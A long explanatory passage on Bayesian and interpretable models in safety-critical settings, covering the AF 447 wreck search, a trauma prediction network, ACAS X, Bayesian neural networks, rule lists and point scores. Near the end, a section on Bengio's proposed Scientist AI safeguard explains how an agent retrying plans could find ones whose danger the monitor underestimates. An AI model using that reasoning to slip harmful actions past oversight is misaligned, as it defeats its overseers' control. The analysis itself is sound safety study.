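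In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), Stone writes that it would have been better for the team to treat beacon failure and the wreck's location as two unknowns in one model, and give the BEA a single map. Instead, the BEA had two maps and had to judge for itself how much to rely on each. Like the plant's alarm, the beacons' silence had two possible explanations, either that the wreck was somewhere else or that both beacons had failed. The team's figures imply a 16% probability that both had failed, before anyone listened for them. A rough calculation raises this to about 27% after the silence.

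Leaving beacon failure out of the model may also have distorted the first map. The published method multiplies a point's weight by 0.23 for each hydrophone track within 1,730 metres. Based on the BEA's distances and depths, two tracks seem to have passed that close to the wreck. Multiplying twice leaves a weight of about 5%, which would be right if each pass were an independent chance to hear the beacons. But a beacon that had failed before the first pass would also be silent on the second. On the team's estimates, the probability of silence on both passes was about 17%, so if the program counted both, it gave the true location about a third of the weight it should have had.

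An overconfident prior had already done more damage in 2010, when a group of oceanographers used drift calculations to draw a rectangle that they thought had a 95% probability of containing the wreck. They had discarded drift paths that looked like outliers and averaged the rest. That year's search covered nearly 6,300 square kilometres in and around the rectangle and cost about €12 million. When Stone's team did its own drift analysis and allowed for random variation in the winds and currents, the possible crash sites spread far beyond the 40-mile circle, and the rectangle fell in a very unlikely area.

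Stone and colleagues claim that the failure to use Bayesian methods in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. This is plausible, but they are judging their own work, and one success is weak evidence that a method gives well-calibrated probabilities. A search that started at the last known position and ignored the beacons would also have found the wreck quickly. The analysis is better evidence that a Bayesian model can be readable, because anyone with the paper and a calculator can find the questionable assumption, change it and see roughly how the result differs. However, the planners had months to do this, much longer than a nurse would have.

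### A network for injured patients

After a severe injury, a patient's blood may stop clotting properly. This condition, trauma-induced coagulopathy, makes death more likely, but doctors can treat it if they recognise it early. *Early identification of Trauma-Induced Coagulopathy*, by Perkins, Yet and colleagues, presents a Bayesian network from London that predicts the condition. The developers built the network from medical knowledge of the condition's causes and trained it on data from 600 patients. They tested it by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back some of the patients, training on the others and checking the predictions for those held back. They then tested it on new patients.

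The network has 14 variables, including three laboratory results. *Bayesian networks may allow better performance and usability than logistic regression* (Wohlgemut, Pisirir and colleagues, 2024), a letter defending the network, reports an AUC of 0.93 and a Brier score of 0.06. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

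Doctors rarely have all 14 values when a patient arrives. The network can still calculate a probability by using its priors for the missing values, as the plant's network did before the self-test. In a limited trial in an emergency department, its AUC was 0.77 within seconds of the patient's arrival, 0.84 within three minutes, and 0.87 within 6 to 15 minutes, once some blood results were available.

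Critics had called the network too complex for early use and offered a score with five yes-or-no items, such as whether the patient's haemoglobin is below 11 grams per decilitre. In the letter, several of the network's developers and their co-authors reply that the network is more accurate, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.83 for the score, but those figures come from different patients. On 230 patients whom the critics followed prospectively, the score also reached 0.93, higher than the network's AUC in its own prospective trial. Only a test of both on the same patients could show which is better.

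The letter is more convincing about missing data, because a simple score needs all its items. But when data are missing, the network's answers depend more on its priors, so a hospital with a different mix of injuries would need to check those priors.

*Early Identification of Acute Traumatic Coagulopathy Using Clinical Prediction Tools* (2019) reviewed several such tools and gave a good rating for study design to a model it lists as "Perkins", apparently this network. It still concluded that nobody had validated any of the tools well enough for wide use.

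### Why so few reach routine use

Doctors seldom adopt models that predict patient outcomes, however accurate the models are. *Clinical evidence framework for Bayesian networks* (Perkins and colleagues, 2017) attributes this partly to doubts about the evidence behind the models, which often only the developers know. This weakens the case for Bayesian networks. An engineer can read the entry of 0.50 in the plant's alarm table, but the entry doesn't show whether the figure came from 200 tests or from one expert's guess, so developers have to record the source separately.

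In 2021, Evangelia Kyrimi and colleagues published a study of what prevents the adoption of Bayesian networks in healthcare. Wohlgemut and colleagues, who include Kyrimi, cite it for a list of factors that affect whether trauma teams use a decision-support system: accuracy, trustworthiness, usability, usefulness, understandability and availability. A readable model helps with understandability and perhaps with trust, but it doesn't make the system easier to use for a doctor who has to type 14 values into a separate program while a patient is bleeding.

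*Artificial Intelligence in Safety-critical Systems* (Wang and Chung, 2022) reviewed 92 papers on critical systems and found that Bayesian networks and deep networks were the most widely used techniques. The search terms probably contributed to this result, because the only techniques they included were "Bayesian" and "neural network". Most of the work on Bayesian networks analyses systems, for example to estimate how reliable a piece of equipment is. An engineer may do this long before the equipment is in use.

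Bayesian models seem to be used much less often during operation. Douthwaite (2018), in *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, knew of Bayesian networks in medical diagnosis and autonomous vehicle navigation, but found no published account of one in a directly safety-critical role. Standards may be part of the reason. Wang and Chung note that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, does not recommend AI techniques for them, and this applies to readable models too.

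The US Coast Guard plans searches for missing people and boats with SAROPS, the program that the Air France team adapted, which is Bayesian but not a Bayesian network in the narrow sense. According to Stone, Coast Guard officers run it every day without being experts in Bayesian analysis. The program gives them a map of where to look, and specialists maintain its assumptions.

Safety engineers have to examine more than a Bayesian network's output before approving it. Douthwaite treats the data, the model and the algorithms as separate sources of error, each with its own list of things to verify. He uses failure modes and effects analysis, a long-established method in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace the consequences. He also uses sensitivity analysis to measure each variable's influence, considers this together with the harm an error could do, and requires more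 evidence for the most critical variables.

### Pictures, sound and free text

Every variable in the trauma network has a name, and a person or a laboratory supplies its value. An X-ray consists of millions of brightness values, and nobody could write a useful table for the probability that one pixel is grey given that a patient has pneumonia. Something, usually a deep network, has to turn the image into named findings before a Bayesian network can use it. The same is true of engine noise and doctors' notes.

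A designer can put a deep network's output into a Bayesian network as a fallible sensor. Suppose a detector reports fluid around the lungs in 90% of patients who have it and 9% of those who don't. A positive report has a likelihood ratio of 10, so if 10% of patients have fluid, it raises the probability to 53%. Suppose the hospital then buys a new scanner, and the detector starts to give false reports for 45% of the patients without fluid. The likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the correct probability is 18%. The Bayesian network's table of error rates is readable, but it doesn't show this change, whose cause is inside the deep network. The Bayesian network will go on calculating 53% until somebody measures the detector's errors again and corrects the table.

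A concept bottleneck model is a more tightly integrated version of this arrangement. A deep network first scores a list of named concepts, such as fluid, a fracture or an enlarged heart. A second part then predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone, often with a simple weighted sum. Developers train the network on images that people have labelled with the concepts. An operator can see which concepts led to the diagnosis, correct a score that is plainly wrong, and get a new diagnosis.

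This works as intended only if each score reflects nothing but the feature it is named after. Suppose the screen shows "fluid: yes" whenever the fluid score is above 0.5. During training, the first part might learn to score fluid at 0.95 in pictures from one hospital and 0.75 in pictures from another, because patients at the first hospital are more often seriously ill. If the second part raises an alarm only above 0.85, the alarm depends on the hospital. The operator sees "fluid: yes" in both cases and doesn't know that the hospital made a difference.

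Researchers call this leakage and have found it in trained models. In some experiments, they chose concepts that could not determine the answer, but the models still predicted it better than chance from the concept scores, so the scores must have carried other information. Leakage is a particular risk when developers train both parts together, because training then adjusts the first part's scores to improve the final answer.

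Rounding each score to yes or no before passing it on blocks the route in this example, but it often makes the model less accurate, especially if the list of concepts leaves out something important. Even with rounding, the first part may have recognised fluid from a marker on the X-ray, as the COVID-19 detectors did, rather than from the fluid itself. Superposition makes this hard to check from the network's units.

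### The collision table in ACAS X

Named variables don't guarantee a readable answer either. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems, to succeed a system whose logic engineers had largely written by hand. When two aircraft come too close, ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, descend or change the rate of climb or descent.

The designers of ACAS X start with assumptions that people can read. They specify how likely the two aircraft are to move in various ways over the next moment, and assign costs to bad outcomes. A near collision has a very high cost, and an unnecessary alert has a small one. A program then calculates the total expected cost of each piece of advice $a$ in each situation $s$:

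$$Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The first term is the immediate cost. The second is the average future cost over all situations $s'$ that might come next, assuming the system gives the best advice in each. The program works backwards from the moment the aircraft are closest and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates the situation from its sensors and looks up the advice with the lowest expected cost.

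The table is very large. A hypothetical version with 40 height differences, 25 rates of climb or descent for each of the two aircraft, 40 times until the closest approach, and 10 possible previous pieces of advice would cover 10 million situations. It would need an entry for every piece of advice in each situation.

A pilot might ask why the system advised a descent when a climb looked just as safe. The accurate answer may be that descending had an expected cost of 0.0409 and climbing 0.0412. Each figure is an average over a vast number of possible futures, and there may be no shorter reason for the difference. A simple explanation, such as "the other aircraft is above you", might also be true of a neighbouring entry where the advice is to climb.

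A pilot with a few seconds to act doesn't need this explanation, since crews train to follow the advice immediately, but engineers and regulators need to know when the advice is bad. They can plot parts of the table, simulate large numbers of encounters, and question the assumed probabilities and costs. If they find a bad entry, they can change a cost and recalculate the table, but this may also change advice they had already approved for other situations.

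The table's size is also a problem. For a version of ACAS X meant for unmanned aircraft, researchers have trained deep networks to approximate the table in far less memory. Such a network may give wrong advice where the table is right, so engineers have to verify it separately, even though they can still read every assumption behind the table.

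## Bayesian neural networks and what their uncertainty tells an operator

A hospital that uses a deep network to read X-rays needs to know when the network has become unreliable, for example after a new scanner arrives. Bayesian neural networks are supposed to provide that warning. They are deep networks with a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. Despite the name, they have little in common with Bayesian networks, which assign probabilities to named things such as leaks and sensor faults, not to weights that nobody can interpret.

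### Averaging over many sets of weights

Ordinary training settles on one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. The Bayesian method starts with a prior over all possible sets and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each one is given the training data. It then averages their predictions, with more probable sets counting for more:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

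Here $x$ is the new case, $y$ is the answer, $D$ is the training data and $w$ is a set of weights. Nobody can calculate the exact average for a network of useful size, so programs draw $S$ sets of weights from an approximate posterior and average their predictions. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) draws 100 sets.

The invented two-weight detector shows why this might help. At a hospital that doesn't use the X-ray marker, its two versions scored a patient with the lung shadow at 0.7 and 0.2. The average is 0.45, so an alarm set at 0.5 misses the disease. But the gap between the two scores shows that the training data did not settle how to score this patient.

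### What the average hides

Suppose two sampled networks both give a patient a 50% probability of pneumonia. For a second patient, one network gives 5% and the other 95%. The average is 50% for both patients, although the networks strongly disagree about the second.

Entropy can separate them. For a yes-or-no question, it measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 when the probability is 50%:

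$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

The entropy of the average is the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average of the networks' own entropies leaves the part that comes from disagreement between them:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total uncertainty | Within the networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Second patient | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.29 bit | 0.71 bit |

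Researchers call the uncertainty within each network's predictions aleatoric, from the Latin for dice, and the disagreement between networks epistemic, meaning related to knowledge. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce.

An operator can misunderstand the word "reduce", because the data in question are training data. A developer might resolve the uncertainty about the second patient by collecting a thousand similar X-rays, but a nurse can't do that during a shift. The nurse may be able to reduce aleatoric uncertainty by ordering a blood test, although engineers often call this kind of uncertainty irreducible. It is irreducible only if the model's inputs stay the same.

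Disagreement between the sampled networks also doesn't reveal errors they all share. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) counts a badly specified model as a source of epistemic uncertainty, but networks of the same design, trained on the same data, may all be wrong in the same way. A hundred networks trained on the skin-lesion pictures would probably all learn to rely on surgical ink, and would give the same wrong answer for a harmless mole marked with ink.

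### How programs sample the weights

The practical methods differ mainly in how they produce the different sets of weights:

| Method | Source of the different networks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout at prediction time | each run switches off a random selection of units | many runs per case |
| Ensemble | developers train several networks from different random starting weights | several times the training, storage and computation |
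| Laplace approximation | a bell curve around the trained weights, wider in directions that barely affect the training error | a little work after training |
| Variational method | training learns a typical value and a spread for each weight | about twice the storage, and many runs per case |

Ensembles began as a non-Bayesian method, but many researchers now treat them as a rough approximation to the Bayesian average. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, point out that the Laplace and variational methods explore only the area around one solution. An ensemble can reach several unrelated solutions because each of its networks starts training with different weights.

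The usual variational method also treats the weights as independent. In the two-weight detector, the weights must add up to 1, so changing only one spoils the fit. The method therefore gives each weight a narrow range of likely values, even though the data determine only their sum. As a result, it would understate the disagreement at the second hospital, where a warning matters most.

A Gaussian process avoids weights altogether. Its designer specifies how similar the outputs should be for any two inputs, and the model predicts a new case from its similarity to known ones. Suppose an alloy's strength at 500°C turns out to be 10 units above what engineers expected. If the designer has set the similarity between 500°C and 520°C at 0.9, the model predicts a strength 9 units above expectation at 520°C, and the standard deviation, a measure of uncertainty, falls to 44% of its earlier value. At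 900°C, with a similarity of 0.1, it predicts 1 unit above expectation, and more than 99% of the original uncertainty remains. (The first figure in each case is the similarity $k$ times 10, and the second is $\sqrt{1-k^2}$, assuming an exact measurement.)

This model gives an engineer some reasons as well as a warning. Its prediction is a weighted sum of earlier test results, so the engineer can look up which tests contributed most. This is less useful with thousands of tests, or with so many inputs that nobody can judge whether the similarities make sense. Exact calculation is also slow with large datasets, because the work grows with the cube of the number of examples.

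### A warning without a reason

The plant's 22% probability of a leak was also an average, of 2% and 49%, but those figures differed because of one named fact, which the operator could check with a self-test. The second patient's 50% averages 5% and 95% from networks that may differ in millions of weights. No bedside test can show which network is right, and their disagreement doesn't identify the part of the X-ray that caused it.

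A Bayesian neural network can help an operator decide when to distrust an output, but it gives no reason for the output and doesn't show what would change it. It may also make a reason harder to find. If its prediction combines ten networks that all give 90%, each may have reached that figure in a different way, so someone who wants a full explanation has to study ten networks instead of one.

Falconmore had to add explanations of Bayesian neural networks' decisions separately, by running explanation methods on many sampled networks and merging the results into one "covering explanation". This came with a probability that it applied to a network drawn at random, so the operator faces uncertainty in the explanation as well as in the output. In a driving simulator, a Bayesian neural network that steered a car began to produce uncertainty warnings about 20 metres before a collision. A car travelling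 at 30 mph covers that distance in 1.5 seconds, which might be enough time for automatic braking but is hardly enough for a person to react.

### Uncertainty under distribution shift

A warning is worth most when the data change, so Ovadia and colleagues tested how well the main methods coped. One of their experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They grouped the predictions by stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. The average gap is the calibration error:

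| Method | Median calibration error (percentage points) | Exceeded by a quarter of the distorted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Confidence rescaled on undistorted data | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Variational method, last layer only | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| Dropout | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The quality of the uncertainty estimates fell as the shift grew, whichever method was used. Ensembles generally held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters in its layers did no better than the original, so the benefit seems to come from training the networks separately and not just from their combined size. But on records of clicks on advertisements, the ensemble's median calibration error was slightly higher than an ordinary network's, at 10.0 points against 9.7.

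In a harder experiment, networks had to assign DNA sequences to ten kinds of bacteria, but some of the sequences came from 60 other kinds that were not in the training data. Even with the best method, an operator who trusted only predictions made with at least 90% confidence would have been wrong more than 35% of the time.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a more exact Bayesian calculation can do much worse than an ordinary network when the inputs differ from the training data. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples the posterior more accurately than those in the table. On small photographs like the training data, the Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. On heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy fell to 44%, while the ordinary network's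 was 69%.

Pictures of handwritten digits show how this can happen. The corner pixels are always black, with a value of 0, so a weight on a corner pixel has no effect on any training case. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the weight's posterior the same as its prior, and each sampled network gets a random value for it. If a new camera adds noise to the corners, these random weights start to affect the answer. Ordinary training usually includes a small penalty on large weights, which pushes useless ones to zero, so the ordinary network ignores the corners. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same problem arises whenever the training inputs obey a fixed linear relation that later inputs break.

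The Bayesian calculation was correct here. The training data contain no information about bright corners, and the prior did not include the common-sense knowledge that corners are irrelevant. An engineer can check the plant's prior probability of a leak against maintenance records, but nobody has records of what a network's weights should be. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) observes that people can't interpret the effects of individual weights, which rules out informative priors on them. Developers choose convenient priors instead. For ImageNet, the *probly* benchmark centres the prior on the weights of an already trained network.

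Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps weights near zero in directions where the training inputs don't vary, which clearly improved robustness but did not remove the problem. They also explain why cruder methods often avoid the problem. An ensemble averages ordinary networks, whose weights in those directions are already close to zero after training. The approximation closest to the true posterior may therefore not be the best one for an operator.

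### Recent results

Later methods try to increase uncertainty for cases far from those the network has seen. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) do this by letting the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training data. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates when the data distribution shifts.

In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) varies the weights only in directions that leave the network's outputs on the training data unchanged. If such a change alters the output for a new patient, the training data did not determine that output. The weights on the black corners can be varied in this way. A designer could keep the ordinary network's answer, which ignores the corners, and use the altered copies only to measure confidence. Miani reports very good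 calibration on large models, but also writes that Bayesian deep learning "over-promises but under-delivers" at scale, because good approximations need too much computation and those that need less bring little benefit.

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test than distorted photographs. The researchers trained networks to recognise sleep stages in recordings from mice, then tested them on recordings from mice with a different genotype, from other laboratories, and from rats. They compared nine approximations on two network designs.

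The best method raised one design's score from 89.7 to 91.9 out of 100 on familiar data, and from 76.0 to 82.5 on the unfamiliar recordings. Methods that combined several separately trained networks did best overall. Applying the Laplace approximation to the last layer alone, one of the options that needs the least computation, gave the same results as the ordinary network.

The study also tested whether the uncertainty could help people identify unfamiliar recordings and corrupted signals. For the design whose scores improved most, the AUC for telling unfamiliar recordings from familiar ones rose from 0.72 to 0.83. For detecting corrupted stretches of signal, the ordinary network's AUC was 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from chance, so it tended to be slightly more confident about corrupted signals than about clean ones. The best method raised this AUC to 0.66. A technician who checked only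 the ordinary network's least confident outputs would have missed many of the corrupted recordings.

None of the methods consistently improved detection of the stretches where two human experts disagreed. In theory, aleatoric uncertainty should identify these stretches, because the signal itself is ambiguous. Sørensen and colleagues separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty and found that the aleatoric part did not consistently identify them better than the total. The calculation that separates the two is exact, but it uses the networks' own probabilities, which may be wrong. An operator should be wary of a display that labels one number "ambiguous case" and another "unfamiliar case" unless someone has tested those labels on that task.

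Language models are too large for most of these methods. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) instead puts a distribution over a small set of extra weights that developers use to adapt an existing model. The adapted model was the most accurate on five of six sets of questions that differed from its training data. It also had the lowest calibration error in three of the four subjects that differed most from that data, but the error was still 11.1 points in computer science, 12.9 in health and 16.5 in law. With an error of 16.5 points, answers given with 80% confidence might be right only 63.5% of the time. A Laplace approximation was better calibrated on familiar questions but worse in those three subjects, so testing only on familiar questions would have favoured the wrong method for those subjects.

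### What advocates and vendors claim

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that a system for safety-critical decisions should be able to recognise unfamiliar cases and hand them to a human expert. To show how a system can fail at this, they gave two chatbots the formula for sulfuric acid and asked whether it was osmium tetroxide. Both said yes, one with 100% confidence and the other with 90%. The researchers also argue that Bayesian methods make good use of small datasets and can identify which new data would be most informative.

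This is a good case for measuring uncertainty, and the sleep study supports it, but the case for using Bayesian neural networks to explain predictions is much weaker. Papamarkou and colleagues list interpretability among the potential benefits, but also write that more research is needed to get interpretable Bayesian conclusions from deep networks. They name computing cost as a central obstacle, and accept that where measuring uncertainty costs too much, the money might be better spent on improving predictions.

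Companies tend to claim more. Nuclear Engineering International reports on digiLab, a British company that sells uncertainty software to the nuclear industry. Much of the software is built on Gaussian processes. Amanda Niedfeldt, the company's head of business development, describes the product as "trustworthy, explainable AI". The article's claims come from the company, including the claim that fusion researchers can learn as much from tens of plasma simulations as from hundreds. The UK Atomic Energy Authority uses the software, and another project helps decide where to put sensors in a planned fusion reactor.

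These are sensible uses for a Gaussian process because each simulation can take days or weeks, the data are scarce, and the engineers mainly need to know where the model's predictions are uncertain. They also have time to investigate, unlike the operator of a running reactor. Niedfeldt gives the example of an 80% probability of one outcome and 20% of another, which an engineer can use to decide whether to test further. But a buyer should ask whether the software can also show which earlier results led to the 80%.

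### Networks that imitate Bayesian prediction

A developer can also train a network to give the same answer as a Bayesian calculation without doing the calculation. Suppose a program simulates millions of checks at the invented plant, using the probabilities in its tables, and a network is trained to predict from the alarm alone whether there is a leak. Among the simulated checks with an alarm, 22% have a leak. For these checks, a standard training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, is lowest on average when the network outputs 22%. The network therefore learns the Bayesian answer without representing a sensor fault.

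TabPFN, from Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues, applies this idea to tables of data. Its developers generated many millions of artificial tables from randomly chosen rules and trained one large network to fill in hidden answers from the rest of each table. Given a real table, such as records of a few hundred patients, the network can make predictions for new patients within seconds, without further training. The version published in *Nature* in 2025 was designed for tables of up to 10,000 rows and often beat carefully tuned conventional methods on them.

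The mixture of random rules acts as TabPFN's prior, and people can read the program that generates these rules. But the network that turns a table into a prediction is as opaque as any other deep network. Its output is an average over all the rules that might fit the table, so a result of 50% looks the same whether the plausible rules all give 50% or half give 5% and half give 95%. If a hospital's data follow a kind of rule that the artificial tables rarely contained, the prediction may be far from what a suitable prior would give.

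In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious version called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and the other would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability. The system would have no goals of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

One intended use of Scientist AI is as a safeguard for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Averaging over theories could again hide a high chance of harm. If a theory with a 90% probability predicts no harm and one with a 10% probability predicts a 40% chance of harm, the average is 4%, and a safeguard with a 5% limit would allow the action. In 2024, Bengio and others published a mathematical analysis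 of a more cautious rule, which judges an action by a harmful theory that the data still leave plausible. Under certain assumptions, the true probability of harm can't be higher than the one this theory gives. They tested such rules in a small simulated game, which is much simpler than supervising a real agent. The 2025 proposal was a research plan and did not report a working Scientist AI.

The planned system could explain its decisions better than an ordinary Bayesian neural network can, because it would average over theories that people could read instead of over weights. An operator might learn that the system blocked an action because one plausible theory predicts a fire. But deep networks would propose the theories and estimate their probabilities. A readable theory would faithfully explain a decision only if it had determined the estimate behind that decision, and checking this would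 require looking inside those networks.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet. The system has to consider at least one theory close enough to the truth and estimate probabilities close to the correct Bayesian ones, and somebody has to define harm. The errors that Ovadia and Izmailov found under distribution shift are a particular concern, because a capable agent will propose actions unlike anything in the training data. If the agent can keep trying plans until one passes, it will tend to find plans whose danger the safeguard underestimates.

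## Rule lists, point scores and additive models, and their accuracy

A Bayesian neural network averages over weights that nobody can interpret. Rule lists, point scores and additive models are each a single model built from named inputs, such as age or a blood test, and a person can follow the calculation. None of them requires Bayes' rule, although one method for learning rule lists uses it. Whether these simple models are less accurate than a deep network, as critics usually object, depends heavily on the kind of data.

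### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user checks in order. The first rule that fits the case gives the answer, and a final line covers everyone left over. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give this example, which predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
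2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A judge can see why the list gave its answer and what would change that answer. The list predicts yes for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, but would predict no if there were only one. The judge can also see that the list, like COMPAS, ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Anyone who objects to using a person's sex can point to the line that uses it.

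Good lists are hard to find. With 200 candidate rules, there are about 300 billion possible lists of five rules. Older programs build a list or tree greedily, which means that they choose the best-looking rule, then the best next one, and never go back to correct a poor early choice. Angelino and colleagues wrote a program called CORELS that covers every possible list without having to try each one. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

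$$R = \frac{\text{number of wrong predictions}}{\text{number of cases}} + \lambda K$$

Here $K$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the cases to be worth adding.

Suppose the best list so far has a value of 0.27, and the program is testing two opening rules that already get 26% of all cases wrong. Later rules can't change those answers, so every list that starts with these rules has a value of at least 0.26 + 0.02 = 0.28, and the program discards them all at once. It also compares openings that cover the same cases and keeps only the most accurate.

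When the program has examined or discarded every list, it has proved that none is better than the one it returns. On data with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list in seconds and completed the proof within about 10 minutes. The proof applies only to the training data and the candidate rules, so a list with other conditions may be better.

### What "Bayesian" means in a Bayesian rule list

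In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015), Letham, Rudin and colleagues treated the rule list as the unknown and calculated how probable different lists were given the data. They tried this on the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The records covered more than 4,000 drugs and medical conditions.

Their program first collects conditions that apply to at least 10% of the patients and combine at most two facts, such as "diabetes and heart disease". The prior favours short lists of simple rules. Starting from a random list, the program repeatedly proposes a small change, which may be to move, add or remove a rule. It always accepts some changes that make the list more probable and occasionally accepts ones that make it less probable, so in the long run it visits lists in proportion to their posterior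 probability. It then picks a highly probable list of typical length. This is one result:

| Check in this order | Risk of a stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder (a sign of an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| Earlier "mini-stroke" | 23.8% |
| Narrowed or blocked neck artery, without tissue death | 15.8% |
| Altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
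| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

Each percentage is close to the share of patients on that line who had strokes. The prior adds one imaginary patient with a stroke and one without to each line, so if a line covered 98 patients and 19 had strokes, its risk would be 20/100, or 20%. Each line also has a range that shows how uncertain its percentage is, such as 19.5% to 28.4% for earlier mini-strokes.

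"Bayesian" describes how the program learned this list. A doctor could read the list just as easily if CORELS or a committee had produced it. Bayesian prediction even conflicts with readability here. Letham and colleagues also averaged the predictions of all the lists their program had sampled, as a full Bayesian calculation requires. This raised the AUC from 0.756 to 0.775, but no single list now accounted for the answer, and they describe the averaged model as "no longer interpretable".

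### Point scores

A point score gives whole-number points for certain findings, and a nurse can add them by hand. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. The estimated risk rises from 1.9% for a total of 0 to 18.2% for a total of 6.

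A panel of experts chose those points, and experts can choose badly. Letham and colleagues found that a newer version with more risk factors predicted strokes less well than the original. In the study that calibrated the newer version, patients with 7 points had a higher estimated risk (9.6%) than patients with 8 points (6.7%).

Developers often let a program fit decimal weights and then round them to whole numbers, which can distort the scores. Suppose one finding has a weight of 1.2 and three others have weights of 0.4 each. A patient with only the strong finding and a patient with the three weaker ones should both total 1.2, but after rounding, the first has 1 point and the second has 0. Multiplying all the weights by the same number before rounding keeps the weak findings in the score, but can push the predicted risks towards 0% and 100%.

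Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe a program called RiskSLIM that searches for the best whole numbers directly, for example between −5 and 5. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + C \times (\text{number of findings used})$$

Here $s_i$ is patient $i$'s total, including a constant, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The sum is small when patients who had the event have high totals and the others have low ones. $C$ controls how much accuracy the program gives up for a shorter score. Like CORELS, RiskSLIM discards whole groups of possible models at once and can prove that its answer is the best available.

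Working with Massachusetts General Hospital, Ustun and Rudin used it to build a score for patients in intensive care. It estimates the probability of a seizure in the next 24 hours, mostly from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The data came from 5,427 recordings at 41 hospitals. The score, called 2HELPS2B, has six items:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any of the standard abnormal patterns, repeating more than twice a second | 1 |
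| Epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes) | 1 |
| One of three particular repeating patterns | 1 |
| Fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity | 2 |

The formula that turns the total into a probability is

$$P(\text{seizure}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,3 - \text{total}}}$$

The score comes with a table of risks, so the user doesn't need the formula. The risk is under 5% for 0 points, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3, 73% for 4, 88% for 5 and over 95% for 6 or more. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which is equivalent to adding 4.3 decibans of evidence.

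Suppose a patient has had earlier seizures and the EEG seems to show isolated spikes, giving a score of 2 points and a risk of 27%. If a technician then finds that a loose electrode caused the spikes, the nurse can subtract a point and see that the risk is 12%, without using a separate explanation method.

Proof that a score is the best available also helps with design. Doctors asked for a simpler version with no more than four inputs, and they wanted to rule out absurd results, such as earlier seizures lowering the risk. The best score that met all their requirements had an AUC of 0.801, compared with 0.819 for the six-item score, so the doctors knew that the simpler version would lower the AUC by only 0.018. The best score from the rounding methods that met the same requirements reached only about 0.75. If the doctors had seen only that figure, they might have blamed their requirements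 for a loss that mostly came from a poor search.

Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied the six-item score to 670 short recordings from a hospital in Taiwan. Among patients with 1 point, 12% had a seizure within a day, the rate the table predicts. All the patients with 4 or more points had one, but there were only five. By far the most common item was a history of seizures, so the short recordings may have contributed little.

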